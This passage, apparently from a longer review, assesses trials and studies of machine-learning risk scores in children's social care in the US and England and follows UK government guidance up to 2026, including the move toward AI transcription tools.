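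These results are encouraging but fragile. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them. None of the six was statistically significant at the 5% level on its own, and a simple count of the relevant hospital visits gave a p-value of 0.10. Later referrals and removals did not detectably change.

The improvement seems to have come from better choices among the children without high scores. Teams with the score investigated no more families overall, and no more of the children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than the equivalent children in the control group, and investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group. The teams' notes mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills think the score summed up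 the family's history and left workers freer to consider the new allegation, which the model did not use.

They could not rule out that seeing any score, high or low, simply reminded workers to think about the family's past. If so, a plain summary of the records might do as much good as a prediction. A trial could test this by giving some teams the summary alone and others the summary with a score.

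The results on race are harder to interpret because only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups being compared may have had as few as 23 children. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-scoring Black child than another low-scoring child, and with it the rates were similar.

The Colorado workers received no explanation of individual scores, and children still seem to have benefited. So if the review meant that a score is useful only when workers can see the reasons behind it, it was probably too strict. Its other argument still holds, since a family under investigation may be owed reasons whether or not the tool reduces injuries. The trial included only families who had already been reported, so its results do not support searching records for families nobody has reported, as Hackney did. Before using such a tool, an English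 council would also need a model that was accurate on English data.

A second randomised trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), had different results. It covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score with the usual case records. The score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence of wider racial gaps. But part of the fall may come from the extra removals, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the report.

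## Tests, debate and government guidance, 2020 to 2026

In the foreword to the review, What Works for Children's Social Care treated the proper use of machine learning as a question of effectiveness as well as ethics. In September 2020 it published its own test of effectiveness, *Machine learning in children's services: does it work?* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2020). The researchers built 24 models with data from four English councils, and none reached the standard they had set in advance.

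### The 2020 test

The councils were in the North West, the South West, the West Midlands and the South East. Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict, eight in all. Each outcome was whether a case would escalate after a point where a social worker had to decide whether to step in. One was whether a family would be referred to statutory services within a year of finishing early help, the support councils offer before problems become serious enough for child protection. Another was whether a child would enter care within a year of an assessment.

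The researchers trained the models on three to seven years of records and compared up to four versions for each outcome. The versions differed in whether they used text from social workers' reports and whether they learned only from earlier cases, as a model in real use would have to.

To pass, a model needed an average precision above 0.65. To calculate this, researchers rank all the cases from highest to lowest predicted risk and work down the list. Each time they reach a child whose case escalated, they note what share of the children so far had escalated, then average those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores roughly the share of all cases that escalate, which was between 2% and 7% for seven of the outcomes and no more than 17% for the eighth. Clayton and colleagues considered 0.65 a low threshold and would want a higher score before a council used a model.

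They also reported a more familiar measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen child whose case escalated than to one whose case did not, so guessing scores 0.5. Ten of the 24 models scored above 0.65, but the researchers called this an "easy win" because the scores mostly reflected success with the many children who were not at risk.

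On average, the models missed four in five of the children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong, according to Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*. If 50 of 1,000 cases were going to escalate, a model with those error rates would flag 25 children, ten of them correctly, and miss 40 of the 50. A flagged case would still be eight times as likely to escalate as the average case, so What Works was too harsh on models like this one when it advised councils to consider whether such predictions were "really any better than guessing". The stronger objection is the 40 missed children, because a social worker might drop a valid concern when the software raised no flag.

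Adding text improved some models and made others worse. This surprised Sanders, who had found that text helped a lot in earlier work with a single borough. He suggested that the way social workers write changes as staff leave and councils adopt new methods, so old reports are a poor guide to new ones. Software for analysing language has improved a lot since 2020, and newer models might make better use of the same reports.

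Better software may not help much if the records leave out important information. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), 160 teams tried to predict six life outcomes using data from a detailed American study that had followed children from birth. The best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark's. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the prediction technique.

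Clayton and colleagues left open whether machine learning could ever work in children's social care. More cases might have improved just over half of their models, though data from further back in time probably would not have. The four councils were not a random sample, since What Works had been working with six in 2019. No social worker saw the scores, so the study tested the predictions but not their effect on decisions. The Colorado trial suggests that workers can sometimes make good use of an imperfect score.

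### Early help in Leicestershire

A wrong flag matters less when it leads only to an offer of early help. In *Identifying Early Help Referrals for Local Authorities with Machine Learning*, Lima Neto, Bailiss and colleagues (2023) used 14,360 anonymised records from Leicestershire County Council to try to predict who needs such help. The records covered children the council had assessed between April 2019 and August 2022. Most of the inputs were education data, such as absences, exclusions and free school meals.

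The researchers built a separate model for each of the three decisions that council staff could make.

| Decision | Share of children | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early help support | 33% | 83% | 38% | 0.63 |
| Some other action, such as group activities | 57% | 81% | 61% | 0.60 |
| No action | 10% | 63% | 12% | 0.56 |

The model achieved a recall of 83%, far higher than any in the What Works study, by flagging most of the children. Out of 1,000 assessed children, about 330 received early help support. The model would flag about 720 children and find 275 of the 330, whereas picking 720 at random would find about 240. At the usual threshold, which flags only children whose estimated probability of receiving support exceeds 50%, the model found 16% of those who received it.

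Lima Neto and colleagues checked whether the model missed some groups more often than others. It missed 19% of the girls who received early help support and 16% of the boys. The share missed ranged from 13% to 22% across five bands of neighbourhood deprivation. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the model was not biased by gender or deprivation.

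That conclusion is too strong. The researchers compared only false negatives, and a model that flags nearly three quarters of all children will miss few in any group. It could still wrongly flag poor children more often. A comparison with the council's own decisions also could not detect unfairness in those decisions. For ethnicity, the researchers had only enough data to compare white children with all other children.

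The model for other kinds of action missed 38% of the children under seven and a half who received such action, but only 3% of those over twelve and a half. A technique for evening out these errors cut the overall share missed from 21% to 15%, but slightly lowered precision. When the researchers applied such techniques to the model for early help support, the gaps between groups narrowed, but the model missed more children overall.

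The researchers suggested showing the model's output next to the case notes when staff sort referrals. This would be a cautious use, but the model did so little better than chance that staff seem unlikely to learn much from it. The researchers also left out 23,420 young people whom nobody had referred for assessment, so they could not show whether a model would find children whom services had overlooked.

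### How the sector responded

On 2 March 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, held a one-day event with the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory and the Nuffield Foundation. Leslie and Holmes presented the review. According to the Institute's *Algorithmic decision-making and predictive analytics in children's social care*, the families they had consulted did not reject prediction outright, but objected that councils used systems without openness or proof that they worked, so nobody could hold the councils to account.

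At the event, Sanders called for a more evidence-based debate. He said What Works would never use its own models in practice, but would publish their code and performance as a benchmark. After the results came out, he told Community Care that anyone who said predictive analytics worked now had to publish how effective their models were. He also proposed that central government or a national body representing councils should police the technology until someone had shown that it was valuable. In *We need to talk about machine learning*, Sanders estimated that around ten councils were using such tools to identify risky cases.

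Two other speakers, Lisa Harker of the Family Justice Observatory and Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, pointed out that rates of intervention vary hugely across England and that there is no national consensus on when the state should intervene in family life. This variation weakens the case for relying on human judgement alone, but it also means that a model trained in one council will learn that council's threshold, which may be wrong for a neighbouring council.

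Thea Snow of the Centre for Public Impact had studied how social workers use predictive tools. Social workers with better digital skills tended to trust the tools more, but were also more confident about overruling them. This supports the review's call for training, because workers who understand a tool need not defer to it.

Social workers showed little enthusiasm for predictive analytics in a small What Works poll of 129 practitioners. Only 26% supported the most popular use, helping practitioners identify families for early help, and another 34% thought social workers should not use predictive analytics at all. Rebekah Pierre of the British Association of Social Workers said that no dataset could replace relationships, and that most children would go without support if councils relied on models like those in the study.

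Directors of children's services were more open to the idea. Jenny Coles, president of their professional association, ADCS, thought further work could be worthwhile if it helped councils support families before they reached crisis point. The Department for Education expected more councils to use machine learning or AI. Claudia Megele wanted councils to spend their money instead on software that could compile a case chronology or send a court order to the right professional, which she thought would save time without predicting anything about a family.

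The argument over prediction continues. In *Predictive AI in children's social care*, Bath, a family law barrister, urges a pause before councils go further.

### What happened to the recommendations

For their third question, "What is to be done?", Leslie and colleagues made eight recommendations:

- Require the responsible design and use of machine learning at national level.
- Connect practitioners and data scientists across councils so that they can learn from one another.
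- Make it standard practice to include families and seek consent when designing, buying and introducing models.
- Fund research into readiness.
- Develop a better understanding of how social care uses data, including the limits of that data.
- Use data to study why families need social care, and test ways of dealing with the causes.
- Focus on good outcomes and families' strengths, with guidance from communities.
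- Improve the quality and understanding of data through training.

Slides by Dorobantu (2022) for a winter school organise a lesson on child welfare around the review's three questions, word for word. The review's influence on government is harder to establish. In April 2024, the Department for Education published advice for councils that resembles the review in several places, including in the *Ethics triage self-assessment tool to identify risks* (2024), but the self-assessment never cites the review. Its warning to councils that machine learning has not proved effective at identifying individual risks links to the technical study from September 2020 instead. The evidence that the models did not work is therefore easier to trace in policy than the ethical argument. Foundations, the successor to What Works, now lists the review as "legacy content".

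**National standards.** Councils are meant to complete the self-assessment before they develop a tool. It is described as having 25 assessments but numbers only 24, grouped under novelty, data, users and impact. Under impact, the department classes as high risk any tool that leaves practitioners little room to reach their own conclusions or that makes predictions about individual children or families. It advises councils against continuing with such tools. A council that continues anyway should set up independent expert oversight and have the tool independently evaluated before using it.

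This guidance is close to the review's position on scoring individuals, and firmer in one respect because it gives a default answer. But it is advice, and Leslie and colleagues wanted a national mandate. The council assesses itself and records the result in its own paperwork, without needing outside approval.

The advice on readiness is also inconsistent. The Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024) tells councils to attempt prediction only if they have high "data maturity", meaning good data and the skills and governance to use them, and to improve low scores before considering any analytics tool. Yet the self-assessment tells councils with only basic maturity that they can still buy in expertise. The councils most likely to buy a predictive tool may be the least able to check it. The guidance itself warns that councils without technical staff find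 it hard to scrutinise suppliers, and that commercial secrecy may prevent a supplier from explaining its model.

On 20 November 2026, the government published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which the Department for Education produced with the Department of Health and Social Care. It covers children's and adults' services in England and has a short guide for practitioners. It is also non-statutory, so England still has no mandate of the kind the review wanted.

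The 2024 self-assessment does not mention consent. It tells councils to take account of the views of people a tool affects, particularly when the tool will use personal data and identify families. The Department for Education's accompanying explainers go further and recommend "co-design", in which children, families and social workers help shape a tool from the start. They suggest, for example, working through Children in Care Councils and giving families a way to challenge decisions.

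Co-design would partly answer the criticism that families are involved too late, but it is different from consent. A few parents may help design a database while thousands of others never learn that their records are in it. Data protection law does not always require a council to ask them, since consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. The review's call for consent therefore went beyond the legal minimum, and the 2024 self-assessment does not adopt it.

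The explainers advise councils to publish details of each tool through the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard before using it. If every council did so, parents could look up what software their local social workers use. Because this is only advice, a council that has published no record of a tool may still be using one.

In July 2026 the Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) reported a national survey of councils that covered staffing, skills, data quality, barriers to sharing records and the use of AI. It also compared councils' ratings of their own maturity with ratings derived from their answers, which is useful because the 2024 guidance depends on councils judging their own maturity correctly. The survey comes closest to the research on readiness that Leslie and colleagues wanted, but it concentrates on councils'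 capacity, which is only one part of readiness.

### From risk scores to paperwork

By November 2026, the government was promoting AI for much the same purpose Megele had recommended six years earlier. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) describes tools that transcribe conversations, summarise case notes, translate information and search long case histories. The announcement does not mention predictive risk models. Josh MacAlister, the children and families minister, said that AI could take over some administration and leave social workers more time with families. Isabelle Trowler, still the government's chief social worker for children and families, welcomed the guidance for keeping professional judgement central.

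This shows what the government is interested in, but councils may not have given up prediction. In 2020 Xantura was selling several councils a platform called One View, which linked their records and could also generate alerts. The 2024 self-assessment still allows for councils that want to score individual children, though it is unclear how many do.

The figures offered for the newer tools come from adult social care. In a pilot at Swindon Borough Council, an AI tool cut the time needed to write up an assessment from four hours to an hour and a half. Similar savings could help a tool for children's social workers meet the review's test of supporting human care. But the pilot also cut the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. A shorter conversation may relieve people who had to wait while a social worker took notes, though the social worker may also hear less, which would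 be a serious loss in a home where a child is reluctant to talk.

Several of the review's cautions apply to these tools even though they produce no score. Transcription, for example, could add to the errors that families already dispute in their files. If a mother says her partner used to hit her and the software records that he hits her, the file describes past violence as current. A busy social worker may approve the draft without noticing, for the same reasons people defer to a risk score. A summary of a long case history can also steer a decision, because the software selects which facts the worker sees first.

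Transcription tools also raise a new issue of consent, because they need a recording of what a family says at home, whereas risk models use records the council already holds. Parents who fear losing their children may speak less freely if they know they are being recorded, and may feel unable to refuse.

The new tools could also affect any predictive models that remain. If Sanders was right that changes in how social workers write made old reports a poor guide to new cases, switching to software-drafted notes would be another such change, probably a large one. Councils would have to retest any model that reads case notes, even if it had worked before.
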